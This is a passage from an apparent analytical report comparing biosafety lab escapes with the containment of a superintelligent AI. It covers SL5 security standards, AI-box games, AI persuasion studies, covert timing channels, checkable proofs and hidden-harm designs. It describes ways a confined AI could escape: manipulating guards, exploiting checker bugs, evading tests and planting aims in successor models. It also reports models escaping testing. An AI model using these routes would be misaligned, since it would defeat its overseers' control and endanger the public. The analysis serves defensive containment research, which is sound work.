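None of these pathogens caused its own escape. At Pirbright, the virus reached the damaged pipe because people washed it down the drain. An AI that wanted to get out could look for a weakness like the damaged pipe, wait until the staff were tired and in a hurry, or plan a route through several barriers at once. The same barriers would therefore probably work less well against an AI, though the accident rates are little help in estimating how much less.

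However, a facility holding a superintelligence could use fewer of the kinds of barriers that failed in these laboratories. A computer needs no animals, needles or live samples, and the drains in its building carry nothing infectious. The fault at Pirbright and the suspected one in Birmingham have no direct equivalent in a machine with no network connection. Mistakes like those in Taipei and Singapore could still happen, because any facility can have overworked staff and poor records.

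A pathogen also doesn't learn about its container. Viruses evolve, but the ones that get stuck in a filter leave no descendants, so the next batch is no better at getting through. An AI that failed once could work out why and try something else. The operators could prevent that by wiping its memory after every session, as Lampson's rule requires, but they can't so easily erase what it learned in training, which might include building standards and reports of past accidents. Biologists publish reports of their accidents so that other laboratories can avoid similar ones, but the operators of an AI facility would have to consider whether a future model might read their reports.

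Staff in a BSL-4 laboratory usually know what they are handling. The student who caught SARS in Singapore did not know the virus was in the samples, and so had no reason to take precautions against it. Doctors there did at least know the symptoms of SARS and could test for it. People running the first superintelligence would be in much the same position as the student. Biologists could judge the danger of mirror bacteria before anyone had made them because they understand much about how immune systems and bacteria work. There is no comparable theory for predicting what an AI will be able to do.

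An escaped AI would probably have fewer places to copy itself than an escaped virus. A virus can find hosts everywhere outside the laboratory, while a very large AI model probably needs many specialised chips, most of which are in data centres whose owners could check what they are running. But once an AI has the hardware, it can copy itself much faster than an infection can pass from person to person, and every copy starts with the full abilities of the original. The need for hardware will also be less of an obstacle if powerful chips become more common, or if somebody outside is willing to run a stolen copy.

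Laboratories' record of detecting escapes is harder to judge. A pathogen can spread for weeks before anyone notices. The Beijing student went into hospital with pneumonia in March 2004, but the outbreak came to light only in April, and health authorities did not officially recognise two February infections until May. Once investigators have a sample, though, the pathogen's genes can help them trace it. The virus on the farms near Pirbright was a 1967 strain that no longer circulated anywhere, which was strong evidence that it came from the laboratory. An AI, by contrast, could disguise its actions and might delete the evidence.

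An AI's keepers can record every signal that passes through a cable, whereas no laboratory can record every particle in its air. They can also repeat a run exactly, as Babcock and colleagues recommend. But they would still have to understand the recordings, which may be very difficult if the AI is much more capable than they are.

The people who run a facility also have to be willing to report what they find. In 1979 workers at a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and didn't replace it. Anthrax drifted over the neighbourhood and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and no Russian leader admitted the accident for 13 years, according to the 2026 review by Dhawan and colleagues. A company or government that had lost control of an AI would also have strong reasons to keep quiet when other people most needed to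 know.

Biologists have often been able to limit the damage after an escape. When a US researcher died of plague caught in a laboratory in 2009, doctors gave preventive antibiotics to 92 of the researcher's contacts, according to *Affected Persons in Laboratory Exposures to Human Pathogens and Toxins in Canada*. In Beijing, the authorities quarantined 747 people after an escape. Such measures work partly because a pathogen can't plan a response to them. Some escapes are permanent, though. One laboratory strain of *Salmonella* has escaped several times, and its close relatives now live in rivers and on vegetables and still make people ill, according to *Genomic population structure associated with repeated escape of Salmonella enterica ATCC14028s*.

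An escaped AI could anticipate a quarantine and try to evade it. But it would depend on electricity and machines that people own and could switch off. If people noticed the escape early and the AI had only a few copies, they might be able to find the computers and disconnect them. If it had spread widely, they would have to shut down a large part of the world's computing, including machines that hospitals and power companies rely on, and governments might not agree to that in time to stop the AI.

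## The strongest physical security available for computers

Governments have kept computers in sealed rooms for decades to protect secrets from foreign spies, and the best of these rooms are the closest thing computing has to a BSL-4 laboratory. In the US, a directive called ICD 705 sets the construction rules for rooms that hold the most sensitive intelligence. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) adapts these rules to data centres for advanced AI. It is a draft written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that wants AI companies to be able to protect their models from the most capable states. The draft builds on a catalogue of security measures from NIST, the US standards agency.

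### Inside a classified computer room

The walls, floor and ceiling of such a room form an unbroken barrier, like the shell of a BSL-4 laboratory, but they keep in sound and radio waves instead of air. Electronic equipment gives off faint signals that can reveal what it is doing, so the room needs radio shielding and a power supply that reveals nothing to eavesdroppers. The rules forbid wireless devices and allow windows only where a safety code requires them. After an alarm, guards must arrive within five minutes if secret material is out in the room, or within 15 if it is locked in approved containers.

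Thiergart and colleagues want the whole network air-gapped, but it may still cover several data centres and even offices in another city. Encrypted links join the sites, and each link has two encryption devices from different suppliers in case one has a flaw. Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure even this would stop a state from breaking into a long-distance link.

The model weights stay in a more restricted area inside a single facility. Only software that staff have tested and digitally signed can run there, and the hardware limits how fast data can leave. Staff have to carry larger amounts of data out on encrypted storage devices. Incoming data first goes to a separate staging area, where software checks it for anything designed to corrupt an AI, such as poisoned training data, and people review what the software flags. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best current checks are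 not good enough to stop sophisticated attackers.

Staff enter through a mantrap, a small space between two interlocking doors, so nobody can slip in behind a colleague. Two authorised people must be present at all times, and two people must approve critical operations on the weights. NIST suggests rotating this duty to make collusion harder. Only staff in the highest of five vetting tiers may enter without an escort. Vetting for the top two tiers includes interviews with the candidates and their referees, and staff at the highest tier are intensively monitored. A private company can't grant government security clearances, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether any private substitute would be enough.

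An attacker could also tamper with equipment before it arrives. The draft requires companies to inspect parts for tampering and counterfeits, buy from approved makers and hold subcontractors to the same rules. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank study, recommends that the US government map the supply chains for these parts and discourage companies from buying them from China.

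Attackers have still breached air-gapped sites, most famously in Iran, where the Stuxnet malware damaged equipment at a nuclear plant.

### RAND's five security levels

How much of this security a company needs depends on who is likely to attack it. For *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from cracking passwords to a military takeover, and estimated which attackers could carry out each one. RAND also defined five levels of security.

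| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs, terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Tight limits on access to the weights, two independent layers of security |
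| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on output, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably take help from the national security community to reach. It also thought off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. The experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels but not about the highest. Some thought SL3 would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder the most capable states.

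Even at SL5, a company could plausibly claim to stop most, but not all, top-priority attacks by the strongest states. That may be as much as can reasonably be expected of a defence against theft, but it is an uncomfortable standard for containing a superintelligence if a single escape could be permanent. The eight layers also help only if they are independent.

### Where AI companies stand in late 2026

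The leading companies appear to be well below the top of the scale. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, the Financial Times reported on 4 December that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. Security at that level keeps out criminals but not skilled hackers working for a government.

Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. But Faisal points out that Anthropic's August risk report excluded sophisticated insiders, and states exploiting newly discovered software flaws, from the scope of its safeguards. Anthropic added that no other frontier developer could meet that standard either. Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 security for companies at its research threshold, which it says it has met. If the newspaper's sources are right, its own security is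 at least one level lower.

Recent break-ins suggest that the concern is justified. According to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026), researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, broke into OpenAI in September. They did it as part of a bug-hunting programme (Rao, *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, 2026). Getting into some of a company's systems is not the same as stealing its weights, but a state would have far more people and time than Hacktron did.

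US officials suspect hackers tied to China of using an AI tool to breach sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). The suspected breach is weak evidence about air gaps, because a sensitive network isn't necessarily air-gapped. It is better evidence that a state can get past vetted staff and experienced security teams. AI companies are now recruiting from US intelligence agencies to counter espionage, according to Constantin's *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (2026).

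Plans for SL5 are further along than the companies' actual security. In August, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) set out a design for an SL5 facility that runs trained models. RAND believes developers could build it today with proven technology. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts and connects them with data diodes, which let data flow in only one direction. Engineers would verify the most critical components mathematically. Users would have to accept limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND therefore recommends such facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and wants work to begin on detailed designs and prototypes.

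The SL5 Task Force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. Its first draft focuses on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. Current AI chips lack some of the protections the draft requires, and chipmakers would need years to add them.

Official standards are at an earlier stage. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a July draft, examines threats to AI data centres and makes only basic recommendations. According to the legal briefing *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the draft responds to the Trump administration's call for technical standards for high-security AI data centres.

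### When the AI is the insider

RAND's security levels rank human attackers and cover only the theft, copying or imitation of weights. Most later work is also about threats from people. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) describes the threat as capable states and sophisticated insiders. *Securing Intelligence* (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026) argues for air-gapped AI, but to keep the data that people give it secure and private. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* cites predictions that superintelligence could arrive within a few years, but its stated aim is to stop bad actors and hostile states from manipulating such systems or taking them over.

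The task force's draft is a partial exception, because it treats an AI that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out of the facility as a distinct kind of insider threat. Thiergart and colleagues think many of the defences against states would also work against such an AI, but they leave measures designed specifically for it to later versions.

A US policy proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would give government agencies six months to set and publish hazard levels for AI, partly modelled on the biosafety levels. These would cover loss of control as well as weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. But no official standard seems to treat a confined AI as the main adversary yet.

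Some defences against thieves would work just as well against an AI trying to copy itself. Limiting outgoing data to one bit per second would make an AI almost unusable, but a much looser limit can still protect the weights. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* gives the example of a 70-billion-parameter model, whose weights would take more than three years to move at 5 kilobits per second. At the same rate, a trillion-parameter model would take about 50 years. The connection could still carry about 100 words a second, enough to send a 300-page book in a quarter of an hour. The AI would therefore remain useful, but the limit would not stop it from giving harmful advice.

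Vetting is harder to adapt to an AI. NIST notes that some kinds of insider crime often follow warning signs at work, such as disgruntled behaviour and conflicts with colleagues. An AI that hides its aims might give no such signs. Unlike an ordinary employer, its developers can put it through thousands of staged situations and examine its internal activity. But the AI might recognise the tests, and nobody can yet read its internal activity reliably enough to be sure of its aims.

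The two-person rule assumes that two people are unlikely to conspire. Two copies of the same AI have the same training and probably the same aims, so having one copy approve the other's actions would add little protection.

An AI may also have less need to leave than a thief does. The SL5 draft is mainly for companies that are close to automating all their AI research. In such a company, the AI would write and run its own experiments inside the air-gapped network, without people fully reviewing all the code. The experiments would run in confined software environments away from the weights, but software can fail to confine an AI. OpenAI's models escaped internal testing in 2026, according to *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). An air gap might keep an escaped AI inside the network. But if the company also trains its next model there, the AI could try to pass its own aims on to that model,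 which the company might then release.

A superintelligence is also hard to place on a scale whose strongest attackers are human states. The draft compares its strongest attacker to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. Ten thousand copies of an AI, each no cleverer than a human expert but thinking 50 times as fast as a person, could do as much thinking in about two days as 1,000 people do in three years.

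But a state can do more than think. A sealed AI can't send spies, use an outside laboratory or practise on a duplicate of the facility, and its operators decide how many copies of it run. SL5 might therefore be stricter than necessary against some threats, such as an armed break-in, but too weak against an attack that uses a flaw only a superintelligence would find.

### The size of the facility

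A facility for training frontier AI is far larger than the BSL-4 area at Geelong. In March 2025 the developer Crusoe announced plans to expand its campus in Abilene, Texas, the first site of OpenAI's Stargate project, to eight buildings totalling about 370,000 square metres. The campus would have 1.2 gigawatts of power, roughly the average use of a million US homes. Each building could hold up to 50,000 advanced AI chips, or 400,000 in all.

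Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, which the cooling system has to remove day and night. Power and cooling equipment has its own control computers, which need updates and repairs. If a manufacturer monitored its pumps over the internet, an air gap around the AI chips would not cover the pumps. The operators would have to bring the whole cooling system inside the boundary or make sure the AI could not affect it in a way that anyone outside could detect.

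Chips also break. Meta reported in 2024 that training a large model on about 16,000 chips was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, mostly by confirmed or suspected hardware faults. At the same rate per chip, 400,000 chips would have about 190 interruptions a day. Software can work around most of these, but somebody eventually has to replace the broken parts. Under the SL5 draft, a technician without top-level vetting would need a constant escort, and the company would have to check the new parts for tampering. People and equipment would therefore cross a large site's boundary regularly, even if nobody ever read the AI's answers.

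Some companies might want to train one model across several sites, which would make the boundary even longer. Thiergart and colleagues warn that their limits on data leaving the most restricted areas might make such training impossible. One speculative alternative is to carry training updates between sites on storage devices once a day.

### Training a model and running it

Defenders of a sealed facility can reply that the largest sites are needed for training, while a single copy of a finished model runs on much less hardware. At one byte per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take a terabyte. Recent AI chips have nearly 200 gigabytes of memory each, so six could hold the weights. A rack of 72 chips would have plenty of memory left for the model's working data. Such a rack uses about 120 kilowatts, one ten-thousandth of the power planned for Abilene, and would fit in an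 ordinary shielded room.

This is a good reply for an AI that only a few researchers consult. They could inspect every cable, replace the occasional broken chip and give no one else access. The reply is less convincing for a company that wants its AI to serve millions of customers, or wants to run thousands of copies to do research, because both would need far more hardware. A superintelligence might also be much larger than a trillion parameters, and nobody knows how much hardware it would need.

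Developers also have to train the AI before they can move it into the small room. They now have models write code and use tools during training, so a model is already active long before it is finished. If it became superintelligent partway through, the huge training site, with its many technicians and deliveries, would have to contain it first. RAND's 2026 design would be hard to extend to that site because it relies on limited access and fixed software, and researchers constantly change the software while training a new model.

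A sealed facility can't hold the knowledge of how to build another superintelligence either. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that some techniques behind advanced AI can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Someone who learned enough of these techniques and had the chips could train a similar AI in a building with no containment.

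## Whether staff and answers can carry influence out

A facility could meet every requirement in the SL5 draft and still let the AI influence the outside world through the people who read its answers. The AI might persuade a reader to break a rule, or a reader who follows every rule might act on an answer that does harm.

### The AI-box games

When people told Yudkowsky in 2002 that no AI could ever talk them into releasing it, he offered to test the claim. He played the AI in a private text chat, the other person played the gatekeeper, and they talked for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper had not released the AI by the end, Yudkowsky owed them $10 in the first game, in March, and $20 in the second, in July.

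Those two games had no agreed rules beyond secrecy and the minimum time, and Yudkowsky wrote a fuller set afterwards. The AI player may lie and manipulate, but can't offer the gatekeeper anything real, such as a payment after the game. The gatekeeper has to keep talking, but may resist in any way, including by being stubborn. The AI player decides how any test within the story turns out, so if the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say it has provided one, and the gatekeeper can't declare that the cure killed all the patients.

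The AI wins the game only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily lets it out. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing that the AI is released doesn't count. Persuading the gatekeeper to accept the blueprint for an advanced manufacturing device doesn't count either, even though a real AI could use such a device to escape. The game therefore tests only one of the ways an AI could influence the world through its reader.

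At least two of the gatekeepers opened the box, according to The Spectator's *Why we must pull the plug on superintelligence*. In *AI Boxing (Containment)*, Bloom and Multicore count five games by Yudkowsky and 26 by Justin Corwin, and report that each man won many but not all of his games. Corwin approached his opponents himself and set no time limit, while Yudkowsky's opponents had approached him.

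Yudkowsky has never published the transcripts because, he says, readers who saw the winning argument would decide it could never have worked on them. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, he says he won one game "the hard way", without secretly paying the gatekeeper to concede.

Other people have since played the game, with mixed results. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a win for the AI. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reports winning one game as the gatekeeper and another as the AI. *I played as AI in AI Box and it was generally frustrating* reports that the AI lost to a gatekeeper who found the game uninteresting. A commenter on that post suggested that a gatekeeper could spend the game "being bored for two hours", agreeing that every offer sounds plausible and refusing it anyway.

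The AI's wins suggest that a clever person can sometimes use words alone to change the mind of someone firmly resolved to say no. But a gatekeeper who gives in loses only the argument and a few dollars, and nobody gets hurt. Some may have given in because they enjoyed the story or wanted other people to take the danger of AI seriously, but nobody can tell without transcripts.

The gatekeepers' wins are also weak evidence that a facility would contain a superintelligence. A human played the AI and usually had only a few hours, whereas a real AI might have years. If a gatekeeper had a one-in-1,000 chance of giving in during each shift, then with three shifts a day, the chance of at least one giving in within a year would be 1 − 0.999^1095, or about 67 percent. However, real staff could wait overnight before deciding and consult their colleagues, which the rules of the game forbid.

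Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". He also suggested variants closer to a real facility. In one, the AI has to persuade a committee. In another, it can also win by getting the gatekeeper to accept a harmful gift, and a third person judges whether it has done so.

### What persuasion experiments have measured

Researchers can now run controlled persuasion experiments with real AIs, although the participants are members of the public, not guards. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people in the UK talk to one of 19 models about a political issue. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive model shifted opinions almost 12 points relative to a control group. A month after talking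 to one of the models, people still showed 36 to 42 percent of the original effect.

Two of the results bear on how a facility might limit persuasion. A conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, so staff who read reports and can't reply may be safer than staff who chat with the system. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model raised its persuasiveness by only about 1.6 points. That is mildly reassuring, but the models tested were all far below superintelligence, and a superintelligence might find methods that none of them had.

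AI is already more persuasive in text conversations than expert human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared several models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The humans included professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The AIs moved opinions by about 14 points, and the debaters by about 8. Most of the debaters then spent eight hours practising against the AI that had beaten them and studying what it would have written in their place. Afterwards they moved opinions by about 10 points, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

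The AIs seem to have won simply by writing more. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held an AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. A facility could impose the same limits, but they would remove less than a third of the AI's persuasive effect. The facility also could not rely on readers to spot falsehoods, because inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones.

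However, among people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A long waiting period before any decision to loosen the AI's confinement might therefore help, as long as the people deciding stopped talking to the AI during that period. Whether regular conversations would sustain the effect is unknown.

A guard would have to act to let an AI out, so experiments on behaviour are more relevant than experiments on opinion. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues asked 14,779 people in the UK to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Talking with an AI for about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, compared with a conversation on a neutral topic.

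Packing a conversation with facts was the AI's most effective way to change opinions, but its least effective way to get people to sign. Its effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. If guards behave similarly, surveys of their opinions would be a poor guide to what they might do, and an AI would do best to look for a guard who already partly agreed with it. Vetting might keep such people out, provided they admitted their views or had formed them before they were hired.

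All these experiments paid people to talk with an AI that argued openly or fairly openly for something. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a subtler approach on 3,160 people who used a chatbot for everyday tasks. For some of them, the chatbot quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever a natural opening came up. After eight weeks, their opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation moved another group by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no version of the question, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points.

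The stealthy chatbot had few chances to persuade users, and for four in ten of them the subject never came up. But the users whose earlier conversations offered the most openings were no more persuaded than the rest. Users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. The study is the best evidence so far that an AI can't easily change people's minds without their noticing. The result may not carry over to a facility, where staff would talk to the AI about its work all day and it could find an opening at any time. Velez and colleagues also gave the chatbot deliberately restrained instructions and did not train it to be persuasive.

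Familiarity with an AI can also help guards resist it. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) found that people complied less over repeated interactions once an AI had proved unreliable. A guard who catches the AI in a lie should become harder to persuade, although the AI could avoid this by telling the truth until the one time a lie would be worth it.

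### From a changed opinion to a broken rule

No one in these experiments was asked to break a rule. Signing a petition is legal and takes a minute. In another of the 2026 experiments, the AI raised about three times as much for charity as professional canvassers did, but participants could give away at most a £1 bonus. A guard who helped an AI escape would betray colleagues, probably commit a crime, and possibly risk everyone's life. A 14-point shift on an opinion scale can't be converted into a probability that someone would do this. For a well-trained guard facing today's models, that probability may be very close to zero.

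But a facility should worry more about its most persuadable guard than its average one. An average shift of 14 points could mean that everyone moved a little or that a few people moved a lot. In the experiments with debaters, 48 percent of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to an AI. If an AI could turn even one guard in a hundred from supporting confinement to opposing it, a large facility would probably employ at least one such guard.

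A guard could also help the AI without feeling like a traitor. The AI could argue that it is suffering, that a rival company is about to release something worse, or that thousands of patients will die while the committee deliberates. Some of these claims might be true. Training staff to refuse bribes and threats would do little to prepare them for an appeal to their conscience. A better defence is to give no individual the power to release the AI, as Guillotine does with its seven administrators, and to have no procedure for releasing it quickly.

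### Why a useful AI has to affect its readers

The philosopher David Chalmers considered a stricter arrangement, in which nobody talks to the AI. It would live in a simulated world, and people would watch from outside to find out whether it was benign. Ideally the simulation would be leakproof, meaning that nothing in it could affect the real world.

Chalmers concluded that a truly leakproof system is impossible, or at least pointless, because an AI can be useful or interesting to people only if it affects them. They must at least observe it, and doing so lets information out of the simulation that may change what they do. If the AI knew it had an audience and understood human psychology, it could behave in whatever way was most likely to get it released.

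Chalmers therefore also wanted to stop information from getting in. An AI that knew nothing about people would find it much harder to manipulate them. But its designers would have to build the simulated world, and their design might contain clues about them. He thought a superintelligence that wanted to escape would almost certainly succeed, though he expected the method to be useful for observing earlier and weaker systems.

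Developers have already given up most of this protection by training their models on an enormous amount of human writing. They would have to start again with a very different kind of AI to get it back. It is not clear that they could make such an AI intelligent, or that it could then help with human problems it had never heard of.

Chalmers is right that a useful system must have some effect on people, but that effect can still be limited. How much an AI could do depends partly on how many different things it can say. A thermometer affects the person who reads it, but even one rigged to mislead could do only limited harm, because it can only show a temperature.

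### How much an answer can carry

A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, enough to choose between two messages. Each further answer doubles the number of possible messages, so ten answers allow 2^10, or 1,024. English text carries very roughly one bit per letter, so a page of about 3,000 letters allows about 2^3000 messages, a number with 904 digits.

Ten yes-or-no questions have only 1,024 possible sets of answers, few enough for people to examine in advance. Before asking the questions, they could work out what they would do after each set and make sure that none of the results would be a disaster. One person who spent an hour on each set would finish in about six months of full-time work. No one could do this for a page of text, or even for 30 yes-or-no answers, which have more than a billion combinations.

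The staff would also have to make sure that the AI had only two possible responses to each question. If it could also decline to answer, ten questions would allow 3^10, or 59,049, messages. If it could choose in which second of a minute to reply, each answer would carry almost six extra bits. Lampson described this kind of covert channel, and the staff could close this timing channel by releasing every answer at a fixed time.

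Short answers make the AI safer because they carry little information, but this also makes it less useful. Suppose that chemists have a list of 1,024 possible drugs for a disease. A superintelligence could identify the best one with ten yes-or-no answers, which could save years of work. But ten such answers can't describe a drug that isn't on the list, and the main reason for building a superintelligence is to get ideas that nobody has had. The same tradeoff applies to an oracle, the question-answering AI that Bostrom and his colleagues studied. If its owners want longer and more original answers, they have to accept more possible messages than they can check.

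Even a one-bit answer can mislead people. If the staff ask whether a new AI is safe to release, a false yes could do as much harm as any long, clever argument. The danger of an answer depends on what people will do because of it as well as on its length. The staff could ask only questions where a wrong answer would do little harm. With the list of drugs, for instance, the worst the AI could do is choose a bad one. If the chemists had listed only drugs with a good safety record, a trial would probably show that the drug didn't work, and the main loss would be time and money.

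This rules out many of the questions people would most want to ask. An answer is valuable because it changes an important decision, so a wrong answer can make that decision worse. People can avoid this problem by finding questions whose answers they can check for themselves.

### Answers that people can check

Some problems are hard to solve but have solutions that are easy to check. Finding two large prime numbers that multiply to give a 500-digit number may be beyond any existing computer, but anyone with a laptop can multiply the two numbers and compare the result. This check is equally reliable whoever supplied the numbers, even if it was a superintelligence.

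Mathematical proofs written in a formal language such as Lean can work the same way. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. In 2026 AIs wrote proofs in Lean on a scale that no human reader could have checked.

One was a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* if *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, after a reviewer found a serious gap in his earlier attempt. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes how dozens of AI agents turned a simplified version of his argument into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. According to Anthropic, the only Lean people wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem.

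To trust the result without reading the 13 million lines, people need to know only that the one-line statement expresses the theorem, that the proof makes no hidden assumptions and that the kernel works. An automatic comparison showed that the statement matched the one in Lean's main community library, and the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

The second, larger case is the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of a large class of mathematical symmetries. Around 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills about 15,000 pages. In October, Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced a complete version in Lean, which AI agents had produced in 24 days under human direction. It has 43.1 million lines, and a person reading one line a second for 40 hours a week would need almost six years to read it. Cureton, Ilin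 and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the work also exposed a problem in a published argument, which their proof avoids by taking another route.

These proofs show that people can use an answer that is far too long for them to read and comes from a source they don't trust. A sealed facility could go further by running the checker inside the boundary. The staff would choose a theorem, the AI would write a proof, and only one bit would leave, indicating whether the proof was valid. The AI could withhold a proof, but it couldn't make a false theorem pass a sound checker. Mathematicians would learn that the theorem was true, but not why.

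But a superintelligence would have an incentive to attack the checker, and checkers are software, which can have bugs. In September the security company Trail of Bits published a tiny false "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean appeared to accept. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) explains that two parts of the software gave different results for the same operation, which was enough to produce a contradiction. The kernel was not at fault. The false proof also needed an extra axiom, which anyone who used Lean to list the proof's assumptions would have seen. Lean's developers fixed the problem within five days.

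The company found the flaw while experimenting with using an AI model to review code, so AI can already help find such mistakes. A facility would need several independently written checkers and would have to treat each as a possible target. That is still much less work than checking the AI, because a kernel is short enough for experts to study in full.

The checker can establish only that a theorem is true, so a valid proof may also have effects that nobody has checked. Suppose the AI proves that a quick method breaks a widely used form of encryption. Even if the proof is perfect, publishing the method would expose banks and hospitals to anyone who read it.

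The same gap appears when engineers use proofs to check software. A proof might show that a program always sorts a list correctly without showing that it does nothing else, such as sending a copy of the list to a stranger. The engineers would have to rule that out explicitly, along with every other harmful side effect. They might manage this for a sorting program, but for a plan to reorganise a country's economy they would need a formal definition of harm, which nobody yet has.

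### Drugs and machines

A new drug is harder to check than a proof, because no one has a complete set of rules for what a molecule will do in a human body. Researchers have to test it on people. If 3,000 people take a drug in trials and none of them has a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000. At that rate, there would be 10,000 cases if ten million people later took the drug.

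Regulators accept this uncertainty because ordinary drugs aren't designed to pass trials and then do harm. A hostile superintelligence could design such a drug. It might cause harm only after ten years, or only in people who also took another common medicine. A two-year trial would miss the delayed harm, however honestly and carefully the researchers ran it. Longer trials would help, but the AI could know their length and make the delay longer still.

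A machine that the AI designs raises similar problems, and engineers can't test it in every situation it will meet. They can take it apart, but they might not recognise a harmful component if the AI used physical effects they don't understand. The evolved circuit that turned into a radio relied on such an effect.

The staff could make the AI's answers easier to check by limiting the kinds they accept. They might ask the AI which existing drug to try against a disease, since doctors already know a lot about the side effects of widely used drugs. Or they might accept only machines built from standard parts that human engineers can fully explain. These limits would probably exclude the AI's best ideas, but the remaining ones could still be very valuable.

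Anything beyond that would require a trustworthy test for hidden harm. Biologists face a simpler version of this problem whenever they send a killed pathogen out of a secure laboratory.

### The anthrax from Dugway

The US Army's laboratory at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah grew anthrax bacteria, killed them with gamma radiation and sent them to other laboratories for research on defences against biological weapons. Dead anthrax is exempt from the strict rules on live anthrax, so many more laboratories can work with it. In May 2015 a private company found live spores in a sample that should have contained only dead ones.

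The U.S. Army's *AR 15-6 Investigation Report* (2015) found that Dugway had prepared 86 batches of anthrax since 2004. It had tested each batch for live spores, found none and issued a "death certificate". When staff used a new method to test the 33 batches still in stock, 17 contained live spores. Samples from these 17 had gone to 194 laboratories, in every US state and nine other countries. GAO, the congressional watchdog, counted 575 shipments of live anthrax.

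The radiation had failed to kill every spore, but Pentagon reviewers considered the faulty tests more important. According to CIDRAP's *Poor inactivation, testing blamed for DoD anthrax errors*, Dugway tested only 5 percent of each sample, and did so soon after the radiation, when damaged spores might not yet have recovered enough to grow. If ten live spores are scattered at random through a sample, the chance that a 5 percent portion contains none is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent.

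Testing more would have helped, but according to the U.S. Army report, the only way to guarantee that a batch is dead is to test all of it, which leaves nothing to send. The staff of an AI facility would have an advantage, because they can examine every word of an answer without using it up. They would find it harder to know what to look for. A live anthrax spore will usually grow with food and enough time, but no comparable test reveals whether a design contains a hidden purpose.

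Dugway's paperwork also gave people false confidence. Investigators found that some staff had manipulated or carelessly filled in the records behind the death certificates. Inspectors visited every two or three years and checked written procedures and the state of the building, but not how the laboratory produced its batches. A facility that certified an AI's answers as harmless would need inspectors who examined the actual tests.

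The Army concluded that the shipments had not endangered the public, because the concentrations of live spores were low and there were other safeguards. But the mistake went unnoticed for more than ten years, until a recipient tested its sample. Trained laboratory staff handled the spores during that time, whereas if a harmful drug passed its tests and went unnoticed for as long, patients would be taking it.

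## What happened when companies confined AI models in 2026

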